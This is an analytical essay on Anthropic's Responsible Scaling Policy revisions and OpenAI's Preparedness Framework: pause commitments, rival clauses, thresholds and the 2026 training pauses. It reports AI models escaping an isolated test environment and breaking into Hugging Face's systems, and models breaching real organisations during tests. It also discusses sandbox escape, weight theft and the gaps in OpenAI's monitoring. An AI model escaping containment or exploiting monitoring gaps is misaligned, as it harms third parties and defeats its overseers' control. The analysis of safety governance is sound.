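Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. It gave three reasons why this had not worked. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as the inconclusive biology tests illustrated. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

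Together these lead to what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If it stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and it loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

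The first two reasons are mainly reasons to expect less from a pause. If Anthropic can't demonstrate that a model is dangerous, stopping work on it is less likely to convince anyone else. But ambiguous evidence doesn't make the model safer. When it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, the older policy required Anthropic to assume the worst and apply stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the two promises to delay may not apply when Anthropic is unsure.

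The third reason is stronger, although Anthropic's main example overstates it. The company cites a RAND report that found the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security roughly at the fourth level. Karnofsky's account is more relevant. He reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without slowing down drastically or pausing, perhaps for years.

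Anthropic could have avoided the difficulty by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly removing the pause commitment was more honest, because few outsiders would have noticed a loose definition.

### Pressure to judge models below the threshold

Karnofsky had more standing than most to criticise the old approach. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's essay on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and started pushing for the change a month later.

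His most important claim is that the pause commitment put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that if they declared a model to be over one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

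Karnofsky's admission is the clearest testimony available that the problem predicted by the experiments on convenient beliefs can arise inside an AI company. He was close to the decisions, and the admission does not flatter his employer. But it supports the change he was arguing for, and he did not describe a particular assessment that the pressure had distorted. We should take the pressure seriously, but we don't know how much it changed.

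Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and let someone who would not be penalized by a pause decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its move toward outside review partly addresses this, but the company still makes the judgement and the reviewer comments on it afterwards.

Some of the pressure against candour also remains. Anthropic still wants to release its models, and it still has to publish reasons for thinking the benefits outweigh the risks. If it finds that a model is highly capable, it may have to accept an outside review or keep one of its promises to delay. These consequences are much smaller than a pause lasting years, so Karnofsky is probably right that candour has become easier. The company can now admit that a model is dangerous and go ahead anyway, which the old policy allowed only if it invoked an exception.

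He also thought a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. Blocking weapons requests had been that kind of goal, and he credited the old policy with getting it done. But preparing for ASL-4 felt abstract, and the urgency disappeared. He also worried that the emphasis on preventing theft of the weights had drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous security improvements.

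One of his examples concerns the May 2025 footnote that excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. He wrote that some staff had believed the standard required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had understood it to be less demanding. He considered the broader goal unrealistic in the time available. His account makes it more likely that Anthropic would have failed the standard as originally worded. It also gives some support to the innocent explanation, that the wording covered more than many of the people applying it had intended.

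### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy, and the version in force until February 2026 let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival caught up. Williams and Freund conclude that all its commitments were conditional in principle. Critics answer that the company and its staff had encouraged people to believe the commitments were much firmer.

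*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects much of the evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Some told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's model weights from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy's first version, had told a sceptic in writing that its conditions for pausing were "very clear", and called the opposing view lazy.

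Hubinger replied in 2026 that people were misusing his comment. He had been correcting someone who claimed the policy did not state when Anthropic would pause. He had not claimed that the conditions would never change. Habryka thought this missed the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still want to pause when the time came, because they could change the document if they did not.

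Hubinger is right about what the text said, but Habryka's objection matters more to anyone who relied on it. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly when the company would rather not pause. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of the point. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He said this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself in the criticism.

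It is harder to establish who relied on the promise and what they lost. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering tougher rules. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. He thought the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Karnofsky accepted that the complaints were probably partly true but was surprised at how few people gave specifics.

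Anthropic's internal timetable strengthens the complaint about reliance. According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. For another year, outsiders could still cite the pause commitment while the person leading work on the policy was trying to remove it. Someone deciding whether to join the company during that year would have wanted to know about that effort, even if there was perhaps no settled decision to disclose. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before it took effect.

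Some of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pause commitment. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also thought the company should stop scaling for other reasons. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. They objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it was never likely to keep, and thought it should now lose some trust. Karnofsky, by contrast, wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening the policy.

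Both attitudes are reasonable, but they conflict. If nobody minds when a company loosens its policy, the company has little reason to resist pressure to loosen it. If people punish every revision equally, a company with a bad rule may keep it or quietly reinterpret it. Karnofsky thought bad policies should be easier to change than good ones, but this is hard to arrange because the company and its critics will usually disagree about which policies are bad.

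### A condition that readers could have missed

Mowshowitz wrote, "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." He acknowledged that the old policy contained a condition about rivals, but thought it read like a provision for emergencies. Few readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone else did.

Version 3.0 also shifts the burden of proof to those who think the company should wait. Under the old clause, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them in response to a less careful rival. Under the new version, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts from weaker promises and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

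If Anthropic had clear evidence of a significant lead at the highest threshold, it would still have to delay until it could argue that the risk was contained. Mowshowitz therefore goes slightly too far when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to pass the thresholds first unless others explicitly commit to holding back. His description is accurate if the lead is narrow or if Anthropic lacks clear evidence of it.

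### Why Anthropic did not wait for the old clause

Several people asked Karnofsky why Anthropic had not kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Invoking the clause would at least have required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press for regulation.

He gave three main answers. First, the company would have had two incompatible plans, a policy that demanded near-perfect safeguards and a roadmap with goals that staff could reach. Second, invoking the clause would not have alarmed anyone, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. Third, the episode might have taught other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient without the public reacting. He preferred to change the policy openly before that moment, which he thought might come soon.

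His point about the two plans is persuasive, since employees need to know which safety work comes first. The prediction about public alarm is a plausible guess. The third answer also has a drawback, because other developers could learn much the same lesson from an early revision. Williams and Freund worry that those developers will cite Anthropic's change when they weaken their own promises, but won't adopt its reporting requirements in exchange.

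Anthropic removed the promise based on a forecast, before any pause had fallen due. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Critics can say that Anthropic never gave the promise a chance to work, while defenders can say that a company should revise a rule early, when it can still think about the matter calmly. The case for fixing rules early rests on the same idea, so the early timing can't be a decisive objection to Anthropic's change.

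Version 3.0 keeps part of the old clause's disclosure requirement. If Anthropic goes ahead because it adds little to an already high risk, its Risk Report must compare its models with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. However, a duty to describe such efforts is weaker than a duty to make them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts fall short by its own reasoning, because if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, the company should be campaigning much harder for it.

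### Danger that rises without an alarm

Chris Painter of METR liked the published roadmaps and the emphasis on reporting risk. But he told TIME, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that without thresholds there might be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

A series of Risk Reports could drift as NASA's reviews of the shuttle's seals did, if each report found only a small increase in risk over the one before. Version 3.0 calls for Anthropic to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and to try hard to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. These comparisons are useful, but small increases can still add up under them.

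Karnofsky replies that the tripwire never worked as people imagined. He had once expected a model to cross a line early enough for people to prevent serious danger and clearly enough to justify urgent action. When the biology results stayed inconclusive, he decided that he had been wrong to expect this.

He is right that the thresholds were faulty as an alarm. But a fixed threshold can still show how far a company has moved, even if nobody can say exactly when the company passed it. Version 3.0 retains something like this, since each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and whether it meets the matching standards. This protection works only if the thresholds stay the same, and Anthropic revised two of the four within five months.

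### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they see the loss as smaller than many critics do.

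They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, and by its own account fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency, as it did. They prefer the last. Whether they are right depends mainly on how likely Anthropic was to honour the promise. Even a modest chance might have been worth keeping if the pause would have come at the most dangerous time.

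They also suggest that Anthropic could have given up less by promising minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or by requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither measure would have required the company to wait for its rivals, so the collective action problem does not explain why it made no such commitment.

### Four revisions by July

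Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised the policy four more times. Some changes gave outsiders more influence and others adjusted the thresholds, so calling the period simply a tightening or a loosening would be misleading.

| Version | Oversight and reporting | Thresholds and pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Changed how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports | Redefined the AI research threshold, and stated that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover |
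| 3.2, 29 April | Let the LTBT demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for it | None |
| 3.3, 26 May | Refined when Anthropic must analyse an individual model between Risk Reports | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Required disclosure of every redaction, but let fewer staff read the complete reports | Redefined the AI research threshold again |

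Version 3.2 made the most important improvement to oversight by letting the LTBT request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if the model is not highly capable and the report is not heavily redacted. This fills much of the gap in version 3.0 if the trustees use the power. However, the review may be private, and Mowshowitz had already written that he saw little reason to put much trust in the LTBT, given its composition.

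Version 3.4 tightened the rules on disclosing redactions but loosened those on internal access. Anthropic must now disclose that it has made a redaction and aim to give a brief reason. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. It must show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some material facts were too sensitive to share so widely. The company had presented wide internal access as a check on excessive redaction, so the change weakens that check, although 200 employees are still a lot of potential whistleblowers.

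The weapons threshold became stricter in one respect and looser in another. It now covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, whereas version 3.0 referred to effects far beyond the pandemic's. But a model now meets the threshold only if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without recruiting one. Previously, the model had only to help an expert team significantly. Which change matters more could depend on the case.

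### Moving the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic also uses the AI research threshold to define a highly capable model. Both of the remaining promises to delay and the compulsory outside review depend on that definition, so whenever Anthropic redefines the threshold, it also changes when they apply.

Anthropic's models had already come close to an earlier, lower threshold. Until February 2026, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but it reported that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed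 that threshold and kept only the higher one, which applied to models that could compress two years of progress into one.

Discussions inside Anthropic had started a year before the change, long before Opus 4.6, although the timing looks convenient. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models. It published one for Opus 4.6, so it did much of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required. But the policy no longer set a definite point at which Anthropic would owe the public that work.

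Readers then found the remaining threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, unclear. It could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive, which might speed up progress much less. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning. On its public update page, Anthropic called this a minor clarification that did not significantly change the substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

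By version 3.4, there were two ways to cross the threshold. One was for Anthropic to find that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other was for it to observe or expect improvement in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, with automated research a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The normal rate was either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever was higher.

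In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

In another hypothetical case, progress would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. This doubles the rate, because threefold growth would take two years to produce the same gain. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so this does not count as dramatic acceleration under version 3.4. Anthropic addressed this case directly and decided that the threshold should not apply.

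Its reason is that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI builds still better AI at an increasing rate. If one force speeds progress up and another slows it down equally, the trend may continue unchanged. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, and Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to define in a usable way.

But even if progress were steady, it would be worrying for a company's models to do most of its research, because the company would depend on them to build their successors and often to produce the evidence that those successors are safe. Anthropic's separate category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings would cover this case, but there the company promises only to report on the risk, not to delay. Models that fully replaced its researchers would still trigger the higher threshold, so the gap concerns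 models that do a great deal of the research but not quite all of it.

The original wording was so unclear that it is hard to say whether the two redefinitions loosened version 3.0. The route through full replacement may have made the threshold easier to reach, but the ruling on steady progress and the stricter baseline made it harder. Anthropic much more clearly loosened the policy when it dropped the threshold for entry-level research. Since then, Anthropic has been defining the threshold while its models advance toward it, which the original policy was supposed to avoid. Painter's concern about missing tripwires seems better founded here than anywhere else in the policy.

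### The halts of summer 2026

Anthropic stopped some work that summer even without the commitment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

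Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, did not require these halts. In it, Anthropic promised to delay work only in the two scenarios involving highly capable models, both of which depend on what competitors are doing. An accident during testing triggers neither scenario, and cyberattacks are not among the four thresholds. The policy did allow the halts, however, as Anthropic had said in it since April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer.

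The halts therefore give some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can stop when it sees a good reason, without having bound itself to do so, but they are a limited test of it. If the breaches prompted the halts, as the timing suggests, Anthropic was responding to harm that had already happened and that the victims could confirm. The old commitment was meant for a harder case, in which the danger was still only predicted and the evidence was ambiguous. It also made adequate safeguards the condition for ending a pause, whereas under version 3.4 Anthropic could resume whenever it judged it was ready.

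Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt its own interests. Going several weeks without some of its training environments may have been expensive, but it was a much smaller step than halting development of a new model until the safeguards were ready.

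## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the rival clause and the training pauses of 2026

When Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, OpenAI's framework still contained a rule to halt development of the most dangerous models, though OpenAI had rewritten that rule in 2025. In August 2026 one of OpenAI's models came close enough to the threshold for the rule to matter, and the company stopped some of its training. Several of the pauses that followed had little to do with the rule.

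### The 2023 and 2025 versions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of risk. They rated it twice using the same tests, first without its safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

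OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, keeps only two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
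| Harm in question | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury for thousands |
| Before release | A rating of medium or below with safeguards in place | For a High or Critical model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| During development | A rating of high or below with safeguards in place | For a High model, security controls. For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires |
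| Testing | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each release the framework covers, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

The biggest change is to the release rule. The old method was to rerun capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, which OpenAI reasonably called flawed. A model that refuses every test question will score low, but a patient attacker may still get the answers out of it. Some protections, such as monitoring accounts and banning abusers, don't affect test scores. Under the 2025 version, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each one, and report how well those safeguards work.

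The old rule, which barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored high with safeguards in place, was cruder but harder to dispute. Now the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI wrote in its change log that it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. But in February 2025, its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still gave medium as the limit for release. The company may have meant that it treated low and medium models alike, which was true under the old rules. However, those rules also required safeguards to bring a more dangerous model down to medium, and the new text has no equivalent level.

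The 2025 version lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity but narrowed the criteria for biological and chemical weapons. In cybersecurity, a model used to be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across all software projects. Now it only has to do this for many well-protected critical systems. For biological and chemical weapons, a model used to be High if it helped an expert develop any new threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. OpenAI dropped both criteria. A model is now Critical only if it can help create a highly dangerous new agent or carry out the whole process of making a weapon without human help.

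OpenAI also narrowed the autonomy category. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself without much help, or get past the company's security to steal its own weights. OpenAI has since moved those abilities to a "research category", which it studies without fixed thresholds. For AI research, a model is now Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has produced a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator, and a company relying on it would stop rather late, because three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

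In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, after deciding that it did not meet all five of its new criteria for tracking a risk: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have rated a model high if it could sway people as well as a "country-wide change agent", and could not have released it until safeguards lowered the rating. The company now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which sets a level at which it must withhold a model. OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need remedies from society as a whole, which is plausible for everyday propaganda but less so for an election that nobody can rerun. OpenAI's separately published legal compliance document does cover harmful manipulation.

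The new definition of severe harm is clearer than the old one, since "many individuals" could have meant almost any number. It probably also excludes some disasters that the old one would have covered, such as an attack that killed several hundred people.

OpenAI also no longer promises independent audits of its test results, a change missing from the change log's list of key changes. The list does include the fact that OpenAI "deprioritized" its safety drills, which it was supposed to hold at least once a year. The 2023 framework described the drills as practice for emergencies, including ways to test the company's response against the pressures of its own business and culture. OpenAI replaced them with continuous attempts to break its safeguards, which test the technology but not how executives respond.

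OpenAI also made some of the rules stricter. A model at the High level in cybersecurity now needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI can use it internally on a large scale. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with clearer guidance for staff. It justifies automated testing by arguing that better reasoning methods let the company improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so slow expert studies can't cover every release.

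Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the first version in December 2023, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He was pleasantly surprised by it but thought the critical thresholds were too high, and he warned that it depended on people honouring its spirit. The 2025 version partly addresses his complaint about thresholds for cybersecurity but strengthens it for autonomy. It also depends more on people honouring its spirit, because it uses the word "sufficiently" where the first version used a rating.

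### The rival clause

The 2023 framework had no exception for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. This change loosened the framework, but OpenAI attached four conditions, some of which outsiders can check much more fully than others.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. A forecast is not enough, which makes the clause stricter than Anthropic's from 2024. OpenAI's announcement mentions only rivals that release such a system, but the framework also mentions rivals that develop one. Outsiders could challenge a false claim about a released model by testing it, but they would have much more trouble challenging a claim about a model the rival had not released.

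OpenAI must also assess that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This assessment is the most important of the four, but nobody outside OpenAI has a role in it. To illustrate its importance with invented numbers, suppose 100 attackers each use whichever company's model is easier to misuse. OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 percent of them and a rival's would stop 40 percent, so they all choose the rival's model and 60 succeed. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they would stop only 50 percent, the attackers still choose the rival's model and 60 still succeed.

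But suppose 30 of the attackers can't get access to the rival's model. On average, 1.5 of those 30 would succeed under OpenAI's original safeguards and 15 under the relaxed ones, which raises the total from 43.5 to 57, or by almost a third. The result depends on who can use which model and how capable each model is. A company that wants to relax its safeguards will find it easy to assume the first case.

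The clause next requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. Anyone could see whether it had done so, which is the main difference between using the clause and quietly changing standards. But the framework sets no deadline for the acknowledgment and, unlike METR's 2023 proposal, does not require OpenAI to admit to any danger.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up. The company added this condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition would work well between two developers that both adopted it, since neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. It is much weaker against a developer that makes no such promise. If that developer's safeguards stop 40 percent of attackers, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by stopping 41 percent, and only its own assessment of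 the overall risk would keep it from doing so.

The decision would go through the usual process, which includes a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership and a board that can reverse the decision. The framework sets no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

OpenAI argues that a careless competitor can raise the danger for everyone and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards do. That is true when attackers can easily switch to the competitor's model. OpenAI can also say it set the conditions before it needed them, which is better than improvising an exception as Europe's finance ministers did in 2003. Critics tend to see the clause as permission for OpenAI to lower its safeguards to match the least careful developer's. Zach Stein-Perlman's objection to Anthropic's 2024 clause applies here too, because OpenAI's clause doesn't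 require the company to stay behind the leaders in order to use it.

The conditions are better than the critics' reading suggests, and a company that honoured them all could rarely lower its safeguards far. But OpenAI may not need the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release. OpenAI can therefore take a careless rival into account in an ordinary decision, without acknowledging this publicly or promising to remain more protective, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice the reinterpretation.

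None of the four main announcements OpenAI made about its new model between 7 August and 3 September 2026 cites the rival clause. The company was adding safeguards during those weeks, so it did not need the clause.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 decisions had different triggers, and the framework required some of them much more clearly than others.

| When | What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework called for |
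|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A review of the safeguards, but no pause |
| 7 August | Paused work on the Astra model that lacked stricter security | Stronger safeguards, and possibly a complete halt |
| Announced 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | Nothing specific |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | Probably a delay until safeguards were ready |
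| 1 to 3 September | Rated Astra Critical, then released it | Release permitted if OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | A review of the safeguards, but no pause |
| Autumn | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | A delay, if OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient |

The first of these pauses followed an accident in July. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and cleared the other work case by case.

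The framework did not require OpenAI to pause. Whether it requires a halt depends on what a model can do, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. If the company finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must review them, but it may continue during the review. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is debatable whether that includes a cybersecurity test.

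The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework anticipated this kind of danger. Its entry on High cybersecurity capability warned that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The framework turned this warning into a rule for internal use, but did not clearly apply it to research and testing, where the failure occurred.

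### 7 August: a threshold OpenAI could not rule out

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused whatever internal work on Astra did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on further tests.

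The press reported this as an application of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI was slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. It added that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold.

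The wording is less clear than these reports suggest. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but elsewhere the framework requires such models to have sufficient safeguards during development. The halt might therefore end once OpenAI has written a list of safeguards, or only once the safeguards work, which could take months. The framework lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones.

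When OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, the 2025 version calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards, but it does not clearly extend the halt to that case. The 2023 version did, and it gave an example in which staff forecast that a model would become critical in cybersecurity within six months. In the example, OpenAI stops training the model until it has the necessary safeguards, and outside auditors confirm the result if the company can find qualified ones.

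The events of August resembled that example, except that OpenAI did not have six months to prepare, because it learned of the possible problem from a model it had already built. It also stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls, whereas the 2023 text would have required it to stop all training of the model except work to make it safer. On the most natural reading of the 2025 text, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards at once, and it did. It is less clear whether OpenAI also had to stop everything.

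Still, this is fairly good evidence that a threshold written years earlier affected a real decision. OpenAI announced an awkward finding within a day, before its safeguards were ready. It could have waited for more conclusive tests, as companies have often been tempted to do when results are ambiguous. The Hugging Face incident probably helped, because it had just made complacency harder to defend.

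### The two-week pause and the larger run

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practises tasks for rewards. The company had also put its largest planned RL run on hold, and many other research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused certain training "after" the incident to harden its systems.

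The dates suggest that the Critical threshold did not trigger this pause. If the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, as OpenAI's past tense implies, it had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results may already have worried people, so we can't rule out that the threshold had some influence. But the pause covered more than Astra, and nothing in the framework called for a fixed-length pause in training a whole group of models.

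The framework is more likely to have required the pause of the larger run. That run was meant to train future versions of Astra, which OpenAI could reasonably expect to be at least as good at hacking, so it would need sufficient safeguards from the start. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

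OpenAI decided what those requirements were, whether it had met them, and when to resume. Outsiders could not check this at the time, and OpenAI did not announce the restart until four days later. The delay could have been expensive, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work as a whole. But OpenAI reported the pause itself, after the fact, so readers have to trust it about the length and the cost.

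OpenAI's competitors did not pause when it did. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and then reported halts of its own on 31 August. So OpenAI paused without any assurance that others would follow, which is more than we would expect from the argument about collective action. The pauses were short, though, and a company might pause for two weeks even if it would never do so for a year.

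### The monitoring gap

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or every other use of a model with tools, which left gaps in its monitoring of research and testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which implies that the test ran without at least some of them.

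The new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The requirement covers every use of Astra with tools, as well as all RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

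OpenAI later replayed the July incident through this system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, since OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour to look for. But with a margin of 30 hours, even a much slower system might have prevented the break-in.

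OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models does, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. This use is ongoing, unlike a two-week pause, and a rival that didn't monitor its models could use the same chips for more research. OpenAI would likely apply its rival clause to a safeguard like this one if it ever wanted to use the clause.

The 2025 framework listed monitoring among the safeguards that OpenAI might use, but did not require this degree of coverage. After the incident, the company went well beyond what the framework required, but it could return to those requirements without amending the framework.

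### The Preparedness team

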